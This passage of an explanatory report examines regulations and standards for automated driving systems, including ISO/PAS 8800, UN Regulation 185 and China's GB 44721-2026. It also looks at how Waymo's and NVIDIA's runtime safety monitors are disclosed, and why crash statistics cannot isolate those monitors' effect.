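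ISO 21448, the companion standard, covers a function's limits and foreseeable misuse. For example, NVIDIA says that failures to detect a pedestrian in the vehicle's path must be sufficiently rare. A runtime monitor can support the safety argument if it lets the vehicle respond safely to some of these failures, but the developer must then show how often the monitor itself fails.

ISO/PAS 8800 concerns the AI components. Nolte and colleagues report that it gives guidance on development processes, including monitoring the AI's performance throughout the system's life. Unlike a monitor that reacts within a second, this monitoring helps the manufacturer check whether its assumptions still hold and whether it must update the vehicles or, in severe cases, take them off the road.

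The document gives no specific method for linking the AI measures to the safety requirements of the whole vehicle, a gap that Werling and colleagues also point out. An engineer can therefore measure a monitor's detection rate without knowing what rate the vehicle needs.

The definition of AI in ISO/PAS 8800 covers models that draw inferences without being completely defined by human knowledge. In dynamic risk management, this would include a Bayesian network with tables learned from data, but not the Boolean conditions of ConSerts. A German application rule, VDE-AR-E 2842, deals more directly with checks during driving. Schneider and colleagues cite it in connection with safety supervisors that monitor a system's normal behaviour.

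According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing as parts of the validation. UN News reports that manufacturers must have their safety management audited and that their simulation tools must meet strict credibility criteria. This partly answers Sifakis, because a manufacturer can no longer simply cite simulated miles, but credible tools do not prove that the tests cover every danger.

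European law already has a similar requirement. Under the text on EUR-Lex, documentation must show that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. A manufacturer could use dynamic risk management to support this argument, but would need evidence for the rates and failure probabilities discussed above.

The UN rules are not yet complete in practice:

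- *Entry into force*: the United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.
- *Interpretation*: a guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes, is still pending. It is meant to explain what evidence manufacturers should provide.
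- *Assessment*: in a working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom points out that some requirements have no matching provision for assessing them.
- *End-to-end systems*: Japan has proposed examining whether these need their own requirements, because investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a single large model made a decision.

A system with separate parts is easier to check at runtime, but Marco Pavone of NVIDIA has said that end-to-end systems rule out the traditional method of designing and verifying a system part by part. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

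GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers Level 3 systems, which let drivers look away but may ask them to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within their operational design domain. If the driver of a Level 3 vehicle does not respond to such a request, the system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition and be able to change lanes to do so.

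This requirement concerns the vehicle's response, which helps only if the vehicle detects that a response is needed. If the perception network misses a lorry and no monitor detects the error, nothing triggers the call to the driver or the manoeuvre.

A draft amendment to China's traffic law would make manufacturers and importers legally responsible for traffic violations committed while automated driving is active, according to 肖. Assigning legal responsibility does not show that a risk model is reliable enough to prevent a violation.

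The United States is at an earlier stage. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, asked for public comments on the UN proposal in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). It is also updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and continuous safety monitoring of fleets among the possible chapters, with comments open until 31 July 2027.

### What Waymo and NVIDIA disclose

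Waymo already runs a validation layer in commercial service that resembles part of the research. Waymo says the layer, which is itself based on AI, compares each proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Waymo's layer differs from the scheme of Schneider and colleagues, who want a last layer that engineers can verify by traditional methods. Its physical limits may be easy to verify, but it also uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. The description gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes, how many interventions are unnecessary or how many dangerous plans it misses. It also doesn't cover whether the layer becomes stricter when perception is uncertain, so the layer checks the plan but may not be an example of dynamic risk management.

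NVIDIA's published architecture comes closer to combining dynamic risk management with real-time monitoring. A diagram in a product brief by NVIDIA (2025) shows an end-to-end driving model beside a conventional stack with separate perception, prediction and planning. The diagram's labels include "anomalies and uncertainty" and safety guardrails, and the vehicle follows either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. The brief does not specify how uncertain the model must be before the vehicle switches to the fallback plan.

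The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a version of this design on the road. Kani explains in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the car pairs an end-to-end driving model with a parallel classical safety stack. NVIDIA describes the guardrails in its newer platform as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" for its Alpamayo driving model but gives no performance figures for them.

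NVIDIA's 2025 brief advertises more than 22,000 "platform safety monitors", and the company reports that the core of its operating system meets ASIL D, the most demanding integrity level. Both claims concern the platform on which the driving software runs. They don't show that the neural network perceives the road correctly, because a network can miss a cyclist even when the computer executes every instruction correctly.

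NVIDIA says in its safety report that it is "exploring" how to predict the consequences of perception errors, which is the task of SPARQ and task-aware risk estimation. According to Potter, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, NVIDIA's European robotaxi, van and truck projects were still in development, testing or planning in October 2026, and most still needed regulatory approval.

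### Why good crash records do not isolate the effect

Waymo states that its safety data show its cars are making roads safer in the cities it serves. Real crash data avoid most of the problems of simulation, and more than 200 million driverless miles are enough to measure the rate of common collisions, but they are less informative about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, and by the rule of three, even 200 million miles without a death would not rule out a rate as high as 1.5 per 100 million.

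A low collision rate shows that the whole service works, but not how much each part contributes. Besides the validation layer, Waymo's cars have three types of sensor and detailed maps, and they drive only in areas the company has chosen. The published rate would look like a success whether the validation layer prevented one collision in five or none.

Euro NCAP named the CLA its best performer of 2025. Kani notes that the assessment covers crash protection as well as active safety systems. The complete car did very well in those tests, but the award does not show that combining a learned driver with a classical safety stack caused the result.

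To isolate the effect, a company could switch off the combination in half of its fleet. Suppose cars without it have one injury collision per million miles and cars with it have 0.8. Each half would have to drive about 350 million miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. The total is more than three times Waymo's 200 million miles. The cars without the combination would also expose passengers and pedestrians to the added risk.

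Interventions are a more practical measure than collisions because they should be much more common. A company could publish how often its monitors change the car's behaviour, how many of these changes were necessary, and how many dangerous errors found in later reviews had triggered no alarm. It could estimate how many collisions the monitors prevented by replaying each intervention without the monitor. This would again depend on a simulator correctly predicting what other road users would have done.
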